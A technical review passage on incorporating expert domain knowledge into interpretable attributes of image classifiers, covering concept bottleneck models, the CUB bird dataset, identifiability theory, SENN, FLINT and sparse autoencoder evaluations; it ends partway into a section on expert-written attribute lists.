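# Incorporating prior domain knowledge into the learning of interpretable attributes in neural networks

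## Interpretable attributes, and why training data does not fix their meaning

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a class, such as the species of the bird in it. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers that each turn the numbers they receive into new numbers. People can look at the input pixels and read the output class, but nobody has assigned a meaning to the numbers (activations) in the hidden layers in between. A single activation often responds to a mixture of things that a person would keep apart. Incorporating prior domain knowledge means using what experts know about birds, knees or skin to make some activations match properties that people have words for, such as "striped chest" or "bone spur".

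An attribute is a human-readable property of this sort that a classifier computes and uses. Much of the literature calls it a "concept". *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give explanations in understandable terms, and adds that these terms should come from the domain knowledge of the task. If this is right, no classifier becomes interpretable without somebody's knowledge of the subject. The remaining questions are how that knowledge gets into the network and how much of it is enough.

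### The two-stage form

The usual design splits the classifier into two functions. The first, g, maps the input x to a list of attribute values, c = g(x), and the second, f, maps those values to the class, y = f(c). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this design to knee x-rays. There, g estimates ten clinical signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f computes the severity grade from those ten numbers alone. Usually g is a deep network, while f is small and often linear, so it multiplies each attribute value by a weight and adds the results. When f is linear, the explanation of a prediction is the list of attribute values with their weights.

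Because f receives only c, a radiologist who decides that an apparent bone spur is an artifact of the x-ray can overwrite the spur's value in c and have f recompute the grade. This correction, called an intervention, changes a number inside the model, and the new grade is not a prediction of what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed the spur.

When people name the attributes in advance and g learns to predict them, the classifier is a concept bottleneck model (CBM). *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 CBM papers, states that these models assume the input holds no further information about the class once the attribute values are known. A list of attributes that is too short for the task breaks this assumption. Either accuracy falls, or the attribute values start to carry information about the class that their names do not cover,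 a problem called leakage.

A classifier's attributes can be listed or discovered. An expert or a language model names listed attributes beforehand. Discovered attributes emerge from training without names or labels, and someone interprets them afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate them most. Self-explaining neural networks (SENN) and the later FLINT framework use discovered attributes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also produce them. An SAE is a network that represents another network's activations with a few active units out of many, and each unit is a candidate attribute.

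Both routes predate deep learning's dominance in vision. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, wanted to recognize animals without any training photographs of them. They described each of 50 animal classes by 85 attributes, using an existing table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal, and collected over 30,000 images. A classifier that had learned the attributes on some animals could then recognize others from their descriptions. In the same year Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, paid crowdworkers to label 64 attributes on about 12,000 objects of twenty kinds. The list was too short to separate every class, since a cat and a dog can share every attribute on it. Even given the correct attribute labels, a simple classifier told the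 classes apart only 74% of the time. So they added 1,000 nameless attributes of the form "cats and dogs have it, sheep and horses don't", which makes their method an early combination of listed and discovered attributes.

Networks that predicted classes directly from pixels soon became more accurate than these systems, and researchers turned to explaining such networks after training. The best-known method is TCAV (Been Kim and colleagues, 2018), which tests how much a trained network's predictions depend on an attribute that the user defines by examples. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) places it among methods that look for attributes in a whole layer instead of a single neuron. In 2020, Koh and colleagues revived the two-stage form with a modern deep network as the first stage and a small second stage, which was a single linear layer for the bird task.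 Knab and colleagues count 2 papers on CBMs from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

### The CUB birds

A large share of the experiments use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker with no particular expertise in birds recorded which of 312 yes-or-no attributes the bird showed (wing color, beak shape and the like) and how certain they were. The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts.

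Workers disagreed over similar attributes. For the same species, some marked a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Koh and colleagues resolved this by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets "black wings". They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote. That left 112 attributes, which evaluations of CBMs generally use.

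The vote removes noise, but it also discards real differences between photographs of the same species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original ones and found that they agree on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Restricting the comparison to judgements that the workers had marked as definite raised agreement only to about 84%, so hesitant workers are not the main cause of the mismatch. Other causes are that some birds' legs or tails are out of view, the sexes look different in some species, and some workers ticked attributes of parts that the photograph does not show. After the vote, all photographs of a species share one set of attribute labels, so a network that recognizes the species can score perfectly on "striped chest" without using the chest.

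The original labels also carry little information about the species. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on those labels alone, without images, and the best of them named the right species 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for widely used CBMs and related models are 70% or more. Some of this gap could be legitimate, because the labels contain errors and a photograph can show degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label loses. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a reference band rather than a ceiling. Still, the gap is wide enough to raise the question of what else the attribute values in those models contain.

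### What experts can supply

Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge*, found no accepted definition of domain knowledge more specific than information about the problem. It may include relevant features, taxonomies, rules of thumb, logical constraints, probability distributions or causal connections. For classifiers that base their predictions on attributes, it is convenient to define prior knowledge as anything that experts supply beyond the inputs and their class labels. Most of it falls into four categories.

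- A list of attributes. A birder writes down "striped chest" and "hooked bill" and says nothing about any particular photograph.
- Attribute labels. Each one records whether a listed attribute is present in one example. This is expensive: 312 attributes on 11,788 photographs come to almost 3.7 million records.
- Relations between attributes, such as the rule that a chest cannot be both plain and striped, or a graph that links each attribute to the body part it describes. One rule covers every example. It can also go wrong, since a network may satisfy all the rules and class labels while giving the attributes the wrong meaning (a reasoning shortcut).
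- Judgements of importance. The birder may insist that the bill should count towards the species and the branch under the bird should not.

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of knowledge in learning systems, defines prior knowledge more narrowly, as knowledge that exists independently of the learning task and takes a form such as logic rules, simulation results or knowledge graphs. Under this definition, labels on individual photographs would be data. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) adopts the same scheme and sorts the sources of knowledge into science, general knowledge of the world, and expert intuition. The narrower definition has merits, but in practice labeling takes most of the experts' time, so a comparison of methods that left labels out would unfairly favor the methods that need the most of them.

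Dash and colleagues identify three places where a modeler can add domain knowledge of any kind: the input data, the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), and the structure or starting weights of the network. In one of their examples, from drug design, a chemist knows that a peroxide bridge in a molecule is relevant to blocking a certain protein, and the modeler turns this into a constraint that the predicted probability of blocking be at least 0.9.

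### Mixing attributes without changing a prediction

Suppose that the experts supply nothing, and a network with a linear second stage trains on photographs and species names alone. Let a1 stand for "striped chest" and a2 for "warm-colored chest", each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the score for some species be 2a1 − 1.5a2. Stripes count for the species and warm color counts against it. Now replace the two attributes by their sum and their difference. The score becomes

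0.25(a1 + a2) + 1.75(a1 − a2),

and multiplying out gives 2a1 − 1.5a2 again. For the four possible birds the numbers are as follows.

| Chest | a1 | a2 | 2a1 − 1.5a2 | a1 + a2 | a1 − a2 | Score from the mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, cool | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 + 1.75 = 2 |
| Plain, warm | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 − 1.75 = −1.5 |
| Striped, warm | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
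| Plain, cool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two versions make identical predictions for every bird but explain them differently. For the striped, warm-colored bird, the stripes contribute 2 to the first version's score and the color contributes −1.5, so a reader learns that the stripes count as evidence for the species and the color offsets most of it. In the second version, the sum contributes 0.5 and the difference contributes nothing, so the reader sees no evidence against the species. The versions also differ in what a person can correct. A birder who sees that the "stripes" are only shadow can set a1 to 0 in the first version and get a score of −1.5, but the second version has no value representing stripes for the birder to change.

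This works for any number of attributes. If w is the row of weights and M is any invertible matrix, then w·a = (wM⁻¹)·(Ma). The first stage can therefore compute Ma instead of a, and the second stage can undo the change by using the weights wM⁻¹, so the error on the training data stays the same. More photographs with species names cannot distinguish the two networks, because their outputs are the same for those too.

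A general preference for simple models does not reliably select the human attributes either. A common way to make the second stage rely on few attributes is to penalize the sum of its absolute weights. For a fair comparison, the sum and difference of stripes and color are each divided by √2, so that the change of description is a pure rotation. The weights on these mixtures are then about 2.47 and 0.35, for a total penalty of 2.83. The weights on stripes and color add up to 3.5, so for this species the penalty is lower with the mixtures. With 200 species, the result would depend on all the weights together, and there is no reason to expect the birders' attributes to have the lower penalty.

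A few attribute labels would be enough to identify the "striped chest" attribute here. The plain, warm bird has the label 0 for "striped chest", while a1 + a2 gives 1 and a1 − a2 gives −1, so neither mixture fits. But this works only if the two attributes vary separately in the labelled examples. If every striped chest in the data were warm and every plain one cool, a detector of warm color would match the "striped chest" labels without error.

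Farhadi and colleagues encountered this problem with wheel detectors in 2009. In their main dataset, the labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 because the wheels were on cars, buses, trains and motorbikes, so a detector could predict "wheel" by detecting metal. In a second set of photographs, which included wooden carriages, the true correlation was 0.17, but the predictions of the two detectors still had a correlation of 0.56. To reduce this, they selected image features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, since both groups are metallic, and did the same within each other class. The correlation between the predictions fell to 0.28, still above the true 0.17. This method needed wheel labels on individual objects. It cannot use labels that are the same for a whole class, like the voted ones on CUB, because they don't distinguish between objects within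 the class.

### What it takes to recover attributes without labels

Learning to separate factors such as stripes and color from images without labels is called unsupervised disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general, even if the factors vary separately in nature.

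Under the theorem, images generated by two or more independent factors can also be described by infinitely many other sets of factors. Each alternative set corresponds one-to-one with the original and has exactly the same probability distribution, but every new factor depends on every original one. The original and alternative descriptions therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a method that receives only images cannot tell which description is the true one. If it separates the factors of one, it must mix those of the other.

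The easiest case is the standard normal distribution. If we draw many pairs of independent values from it and plot them, they form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees replaces each pair with its sum and difference (each divided by √2), and the cloud looks the same. The sum and difference are the mixtures from the chest example. The theorem also covers distributions whose clouds are not round, such as uniform ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not remove the obstacle.

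Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns arbitrary data, whereas real images have structure that a method might exploit if its built-in preferences (its inductive bias) suit that structure. To test this in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six regularization strengths and seven datasets, with 50 random starting points for each combination. The random start and the regularization strength mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. The datasets were mostly simple synthetic pictures and the methods all belonged to one family, so the experiments are weaker evidence about today's large networks than the theorem is.

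In later work, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) bring together known results on which assumptions are enough for the data to determine the attributes. They model the data with a distribution of attribute values and a rule that turns those values into a network's activations, and the analyst makes assumptions about each. Some re-descriptions of the attributes are compatible with the assumption about the distribution, and some with the assumption about the rule. Under fairly mild technical conditions, the only ambiguity left comes from re-descriptions compatible with both. If these only reorder and rescale the attributes, the data determine the attributes up to order and scale.

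A classical result about independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, shows how assumptions about the attributes reduce the ambiguity. If activations are a linear function of the attributes and no information is lost, the attributes are determined only up to an invertible linear mixture. If the attributes are also statistically independent and have equal variance, only rotations remain possible. If, in addition, at most one attribute follows a bell curve, the cloud of attribute values is no longer round, which rules out rotations and leaves only trivial changes, such as reordering the attributes.

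Sparsity is the other main condition, and the one closest to SAEs. The attributes are recoverable up to order and scale if each example has at most s active attributes out of a much larger number, activations are again linear in the attributes, and any 2s of the attributes' directions in the network are linearly independent. The last condition involves 2s directions because if two different sets of s attributes gave the same activations, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that equals zero, which would contradict their independence. In the chest example, a rule of one active attribute per bird would exclude the mixtures, since a striped, cool bird activates both the sum and the difference.

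Actual SAEs lack this guarantee, because their usual training encourages or imposes sparsity but does not ensure that the directions are independent enough. Squires and Ravikumar cite two studies from 2025 in which the same SAE, trained on the same data from different random starts, learned very different attributes. Bird attributes are not safely independent either. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) point out that wing and head color depend on each other. They propose looking at how attributes affect the image instead. If no two attributes alter the same pixels, the attributes can be recovered even when they are correlated. A weaker condition requires only that small changes in the attributes act on the image in orthogonal directions. Methods built on these two conditions matched the true factors up to 29% better than competing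 methods. The stricter condition suits "red wing" and "long bill" well enough, but not "striped chest" and "warm-colored chest", which occupy the same pixels.

Another solution is to collect data under several conditions, or environments. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) start from a general collection of images and add further collections, each filtered for some attribute, such as only the dark red objects. They prove that n elementary attributes require only about n + 2 environments, or about 114 collections for the 112 attributes of CUB. Earlier results typically needed as many environments as the data has underlying factors, which is usually far more. Someone must still know which attributes to filter for, so the guarantee depends on another form of prior knowledge. Class labels might partly replace this filtering without extra effort. *Nonparametric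 Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) derives guarantees from the differences among classes, without assuming a particular form for the relation between attributes and images. Squires and Ravikumar do not yet include this kind of weak supervision in their scheme.

Even where one of these theorems applies, the output is a set of unnamed numbers that match the factors behind the data in an unknown order. Someone who knows birds must still look at the photographs and decide whether the seventeenth number represents "striped chest" or a factor that birders have no word for.

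## Methods that discover attributes without prior knowledge

A classifier can learn attributes from images and class labels alone if its designer replaces the expert's knowledge with general preferences about the attributes. Two common preferences are that few attributes should be active at once and that the attribute values together should contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Given Locatello and colleagues' theorem, researchers have to test by experiment how often such preferences lead to attributes that people use.

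### Weights that change with the image

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola's self-explaining neural network (SENN), from 2018, keeps the weighted sum of a linear second stage but lets the weights depend on the image. Its score for a class is

θ(x) · c(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)cₖ(x),

where c(x) holds the attribute values and a second network computes the weights θ(x). The explanation of a prediction lists both. A striped chest can count heavily for a species in one photograph and hardly at all in another, which a single fixed weight would not allow.

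Without further constraints, this form would not guarantee interpretability. If every attribute had the constant value 1, the score would be the sum of the weights, and the weights could be computed by any ordinary, uninterpretable network. SENN therefore has a stability penalty. If the weights were constant near an image, a small change to the pixels would affect the score only through the attributes, so the gradient of the score would be Σ θⱼ∇cⱼ. The penalty is the size of the difference between the actual gradient and this one. By the product rule, the difference is Σ cⱼ∇θⱼ, so the penalty is close to zero when the weights barely change near the image. With constant attributes, the penalty would equal the size of the score's entire gradient, which discourages that solution. SENN also has a reconstruction penalty, which trains a decoder to reconstruct the image from the attribute values,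 and this is impossible if the attributes are constant.

The penalties do not always make the network's predictions depend on the attributes. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) trained SENN on four datasets, then shuffled the attribute values within each image while leaving the weights unchanged. SENN's accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points on QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, and by 17.5 points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Presumably the weights, which SENN also computes from the image, carried most of the information about the class. On QuickDraw, a reader would have learned almost nothing from the attribute values about why the network chose a class.

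### Training an interpreter alongside the classifier

Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc's method, FLINT, uses an ordinary deep network for prediction and a small network, the interpreter, for explanation. The interpreter computes a fixed number of non-negative attribute values from the activations of one or two of the prediction network's late hidden layers. It then computes a weighted sum of these values for each class, using the same weights for every image, and converts the sums into class probabilities. An attribute's relevance to a prediction is its value times its weight for the predicted class, divided by the largest absolute value of this product across all attributes. Averaging relevance over all images assigned to a class shows which attributes the interpreter generally uses for that class.

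Both networks train together, and the quantity they minimize is

L = L_pred + βL_out + γL_in + δL_cd.

The first term is the predictor's usual classification loss. The second, output fidelity, is the cross-entropy between the interpreter's class probabilities and the predictor's, so it is lower when the two agree. Input fidelity, L_in, is the squared error of a decoder that redraws the image from the attribute values, as in SENN. The last term covers conciseness and diversity:

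L_cd = Σ H(c(x)) − H(c̄) + η Σ ‖c(x)‖₁.

Here the sums run over the images in a batch, c̄ is the average of their attribute values, and H is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ of the proportions pᵢ = exp(cᵢ)/Σ exp(cⱼ). H is small when one attribute dominates and large when all are equal. Suppose there are four attributes and four images, and each image activates a different attribute with the value 5. The entropy of each image is low, about 0.12, so the explanations are concise. The average value of every attribute is 1.25, so the entropy of the average is log 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible with four attributes. If all four images activated the same attribute, each explanation would be just as concise, but the entropy of the average would also be 0.12 and the loss would be higher. The final part of the term keeps the values from growing too large.

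If the four images in this example show an ant, an apple, a banana and a carrot, then four attributes that simply mean "ant", "apple", "banana" and "carrot" get the best possible entropies, even though they only repeat the class prediction. Parekh and colleagues included the diversity part partly to prevent such attributes, but still got them when the interpreter read the last block of a deep predictor. They solved the problem by reading earlier layers and reducing the weight on output fidelity. They list the choice of layers among the method's limitations because it takes experience with network architectures, so the method still requires some human expertise, though not in the subject of the images.

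FLINT lost very little accuracy by the standards of its time. On CIFAR-10, the predictor reached 84.5%, compared with 84.7% for the same network trained without an interpreter. SENN reached 77.8%, but it used a different architecture, so its explanations don't account for the whole difference. The interpreter chose the same class as the predictor for 93.2% of the test images. On the CUB bird dataset, where FLINT used 180 attributes, its accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 71.3% without the interpreter, but agreement between the interpreter and predictor fell to 80.0%.

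Even where the predictor and interpreter agree, their final layers differ, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee complete faithfulness. If a birder intervenes by setting an attribute to 0, the interpreter's class may change, but the predictor's will not, because the predictor does not take attribute values as input. Parekh and colleagues suggest using the interpreter as the final classifier when faithfulness is the priority. On CIFAR-10, this would lower accuracy by half a percentage point, to 84.0%.

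### How people judged FLINT's attributes

FLINT's attributes have no names after training. To find out what an attribute responds to, Parekh and colleagues took the three images from a class's training set that activated the attribute most. Starting from a faint copy of each image, they optimized the pixels to activate the attribute further. The optimized images exaggerate the pattern the attribute detects. On CUB, they found attributes for yellow-headed birds, red-headed birds and long orange or red legs.

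Parekh and colleagues then surveyed 20 people about 10 of the 24 attributes learned from the QuickDraw sketches. Each respondent saw the images for an attribute with a short description and judged whether the description matched the exaggerated patterns. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves after studying the trained attributes, and deliberately made four of the ten false by referring to other parts of the object. Respondents accepted the correct descriptions in 77.5% of their answers, disagreed with them in 12.5%, and answered "don't know" in the remaining 10%. They rejected the false descriptions in 83.7% of their answers.

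These results are good evidence that people can see the patterns that the authors saw. Politeness is a less likely explanation because respondents who agreed with everything would have accepted the false descriptions too. But the authors chose the ten attributes, and at least 16 of the 20 respondents had a master's degree or higher in a field close to computer science, electrical engineering or statistics. More importantly, the descriptions were written to fit attributes that the network had already learned. A zoologist who wanted the classifier to use "has antennae" could not have learned from this survey whether any attribute meant that. The survey also did not test whether the explanations improve anyone's decisions, which would require a different kind of study.

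The input-fidelity term seems to matter for these judgements. When Parekh and colleagues removed it, the explanations were still concise, but for most attributes the images showed no consistent pattern. They add that even with this term, nothing guarantees that an attribute is meaningful.

### The missing term

FLINT computes its loss from images and class labels only, so an expert who has attribute labels, names or rules cannot use them during training. The paper discusses methods such as Koh and colleagues' CBM but does not use them as baselines, calling them "not comparable" because they need the true dictionary of attributes for training. This is a reasonable way to choose baselines, but it means the experiments do not test whether labels for just a few attributes would have improved the other attributes.

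The change to the loss would be small. The following term is an illustration and not part of FLINT. Suppose a birder labels three attributes, such as "striped chest", on a few hundred photographs, and the designer reserves three of the 180 attribute functions for them. FLINT's attribute values run from zero upwards, so one can convert a value into a probability of presence with

pᵢⱼ = 1 − exp(−cⱼ(xᵢ)),

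and add to the loss

L_label = −λ Σ [aᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − aᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ)],

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if the birder marked attribute j as present in photograph i and 0 if absent. The sum covers only the pairs that the birder labelled, and λ sets how much the labels count. If the value for "striped chest" is 2, the probability is 0.86. A label of "present" then adds about 0.15 to the loss (with λ = 1), and a label of "absent" adds 2.

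This would make three attributes match their names, at least on photographs like the labelled ones, but it would not determine what the other 177 respond to. One of them could also respond to stripes, and the second stage could use that one instead of the birder's attribute, which would then be correct but unused. The labels might also conflict with the conciseness term, because a birder can easily mark dozens of attributes as present in one photograph, whereas FLINT's explanations on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.6 attributes with a relevance above 0.2. CBM-AUC (2022) trains labelled and unlabelled attributes together.

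### Sparse autoencoders

FLINT can also explain a network that has already been trained, by keeping the predictor fixed and training only the interpreter and decoder. In this setting, agreement between the interpreter and the predictor on CIFAR-10 was 89.1%. Most current work on discovered attributes also explains a fixed, trained network, but the network is a large general-purpose one and the attributes are the units of an SAE.

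Let v be the list of activations that the large network produces for an image. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc(v − b)), v̂ = W_dec z + b,

and training makes v̂ close to v while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one unit, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the original design, σ sets negative values to zero and the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the activations. The TopK variant keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit, and Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested versions of the dictionary at once. The usual SAE needs no attribute labels and, unlike FLINT, no class labels either.

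Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) used SAEs of typical size in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* The SAEs converted the 768 activations of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, into 6,144 units, of which 64 were active per image. With the TopK variant, the reconstruction missed about 11% of the variance in CLIP's activations, and a classifier built on the units cannot use any information in that part.

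Sparsity itself causes some well-known faults. In splitting, several units share one human attribute. In composition, a single unit covers two attributes that usually occur together. In absorption, a unit for a general attribute stays inactive when a unit for a more specific one is active. Suppose an SAE has units for "bird" and "penguin". A penguin should activate both, which uses two of the 64 units allowed to be active. If the penguin unit's direction also includes the direction for "bird", one active unit gives the same reconstruction as two, and the "bird" unit can stay at zero. The "bird" unit then responds to birds except penguins, so it no longer matches the human attribute.

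### Selecting a few units out of thousands

A classifier that draws on thousands of units is hard to inspect even if each unit has a clear meaning. AnyBottle, which Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, introduced, reduces the number by imitating a second, opaque classifier. This teacher is a small network trained on the same activations as the SAE, with class labels but no attribute labels. AnyBottle builds its own list of attributes one at a time:

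1. It fits the teacher's outputs as a linear function of the units chosen so far. The part that the fit misses is the residual R.
2. It takes the images with the largest residuals and finds the patches that influence the teacher but not the current attribute-based classifier.
3. It makes a shortlist of unused units that are strongly active in those patches on several images.
4. It adds the unit with the highest score ‖cⱼᵀR‖/‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the unit's activations over all images, and retrains the classifier.

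The procedure stops when the accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or when adding units no longer helps. On a task with ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added a unit for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

Afterwards the classifier trains again on randomly shortened versions of the list, a technique called nested dropout, so that it can predict from the first few attributes alone. It can then stop early on easy images. The classifier needed two attributes to reach 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

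The table gives the size of the final lists, out of an SAE with 8,192 units, and the difference in accuracy from the teacher.

| Task | Classes | Attributes selected | Difference from teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (easily distinguished objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
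| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The procedure is much better than selecting units at random. Averaged over the six tasks, it needed 145 attributes and ended 0.4 points below the teacher, whereas random selection needed 231 and ended 2.1 points below. Its weakest result is on skin lesions, the only medical task of the six and so the one where an expert's list would be most valuable. There it needed 447 attributes to separate seven classes. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to a hard, unbalanced task and a weak teacher. Their SAE had also been trained on general web images, and adapting it to the task improved the accuracy and consistency of the attributes but lengthened the list.

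After the units are selected, an automated agent tests each one on generated or edited images and proposes a name for it. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check all the names, which is feasible with a few dozen attributes, but their experiments did not include this step. They also state that AnyBottle selects an attribute because it reduces disagreement with the teacher, not because it is correct. If the teacher recognizes a lesion by a ruler at the edge of the photograph, AnyBottle will select a ruler attribute for the same reason it selects a relevant one. A dermatologist might notice the ruler attribute on the finished list, but the selection procedure gives them no way to exclude it beforehand. A few recent SAEs do take labels during training.

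### Comparing SAE units with human labels

An SAE's units are usually judged by how well they reconstruct the activations or by how similar their most activating images look. Neither measure requires a unit to match any attribute in an expert's vocabulary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

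Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) therefore compared units directly with human labels in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained four kinds of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 units, on the activations of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. The images came from CUB, which has 312 attributes, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of objects. Most of the SAEs had 32 active units per image, the average number of attributes in a CUB photograph.

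The evaluation matched each human attribute to the SAE unit whose active images best fit the labelled ones. The fit was measured by F1, which combines the share of the unit's active images that have the attribute with the share of the attribute's images that activate the unit. Because an SAE can split one attribute across several units, the evaluation also allowed groups of up to three units, chosen one after another so that each new unit covered labelled images that the earlier ones had missed. A group counts as active if any of its units is active. This works when the units cover different cases of an attribute, such as striped bellies on sparrows and striped bellies on thrushes. It cannot give proper credit when the SAE has one unit for stripes and another for bellies, because the group is then active on images with either feature, not just those with striped bellies.

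A larger SAE is more likely to have a unit that matches a label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained ones, and groups of units always scored higher than single units. But every SAE trained on CLIP's activations scored well below linear classifiers trained with labels on the same activations. CLIP's activations therefore contain attribute information that the SAEs do not isolate in their units.

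For one TopK SAE, Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 units. About half of the CUB attributes had groups of at most five units, and a few had more than ten. They take such large groups as a sign that the SAE has not properly learned the attribute.

For "cone-shaped bill", the four most activating photographs all had the attribute. For "orange upperparts", three of the four showed birds with orange on the underside, so the units had captured the color but not its place on the body. For "purple underparts", which few birds in the data have, none of the four had the attribute. Some apparent errors came from the labels. In one case, a breast was visibly striped, but the CUB worker had not marked it as striped. Such labeling errors lower the scores of good units too and limit how precisely CUB can test any method.

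A unit might also match a label only because it detects something that often accompanies the attribute. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without some object. If the matched units represent the attribute, they should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. For TopK SAEs on CUB, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 units, but the response to the edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Across all SAEs, the two measures were correlated on the birds but almost unrelated on the scenes. A good statistical match is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents the attribute when the dictionary is large.

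The edits also affected units that should not have changed. Units matched to an unedited attribute changed state in an average of 21% of cases in the bird pairs and 12% in the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Imperfect edits may explain some of the changes, since a recheck rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter. Still, a birder who relied on these units would often see an attribute appear or disappear when that property of the bird had stayed the same.

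### Hierarchies among the units

Experts usually think of attributes as a hierarchy: a rooster is a chicken, and a chicken is a bird. If SAE units followed such a hierarchy, a person could inspect a few general units first and then the specific ones below them. Grandien and colleagues tested six kinds of SAE for this structure, including several designed to produce general and specific units. They took about three million captioned web images, set aside a million for building and testing the hierarchies, and trained the SAEs on the rest.

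For most of the SAEs, they had to construct the hierarchy afterwards. They made unit A the parent of unit B if A was active in at least 90% of the cases where B was, giving strong activations more weight. Then they measured, among other things, whether children were more specific than their parents, meaning that the images activating them resembled one another more closely, and whether a parent's activation grew with its children's.

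With CLIP, the standard TopK SAE placed about 2,100 of its 6,144 units in a hierarchy, nearly all on two levels. A Matryoshka variant that trains with several levels of sparsity did best, with about 3,300 units in its hierarchy, over 1,100 of them on the third level or deeper. One branch went from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs, though it also put angels under birds. Around 1,700 of this SAE's units overlapped so much with a sibling that more than half of the images activating either one activated both. All the SAEs also had parent units whose activation fell as their children's rose, a milder form of absorption.

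None of these measures compares an SAE with a human-made hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues used the known class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to check the measures but not the SAEs. The child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs, so the score orders real categories sensibly. Klotz and colleagues found that the same kind of score, averaged over a whole SAE, hardly distinguished trained units from random ones. A high average is therefore poor evidence that training has discovered anything, though comparisons between a parent and its child may still be informative.

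A hierarchy can also pass such tests even if no expert would accept it. One parent unit had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables as its children, apparently because CLIP learned from captions in which all of them are called "pool". One of the six SAEs had a hierarchy built into its architecture, with 361 parents and 16 children each. Its children were active together with their parents, as the design requires, but almost none were more specific than the parent, and many had no recognizable meaning. The architecture fixed the structure of the hierarchy, but deciding which attribute belongs under which requires knowledge about birds or household objects, which was not available during training.

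## Choosing the attributes and labelling examples with little expert time

Naming attributes in advance avoids having to guess what discovered ones mean, but it creates two jobs: deciding which attributes the classifier should use, and providing evidence of what each one looks like. Knab and colleagues call these concept semantics and concept grounding, and observe that earlier work mostly left the distinction implicit. The second job takes far more expert time. A birder could write down the 112 usual CUB attributes in an afternoon, but checking them on all 11,788 photographs would take about 730 hours at two seconds per judgement.

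### Expert lists

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for preferring a list of attributes written by experts. A short list makes errors easier to find and correct. In fields such as hematology, people trust pathologists more than a language model. Experts also choose attributes that can be seen in an image.

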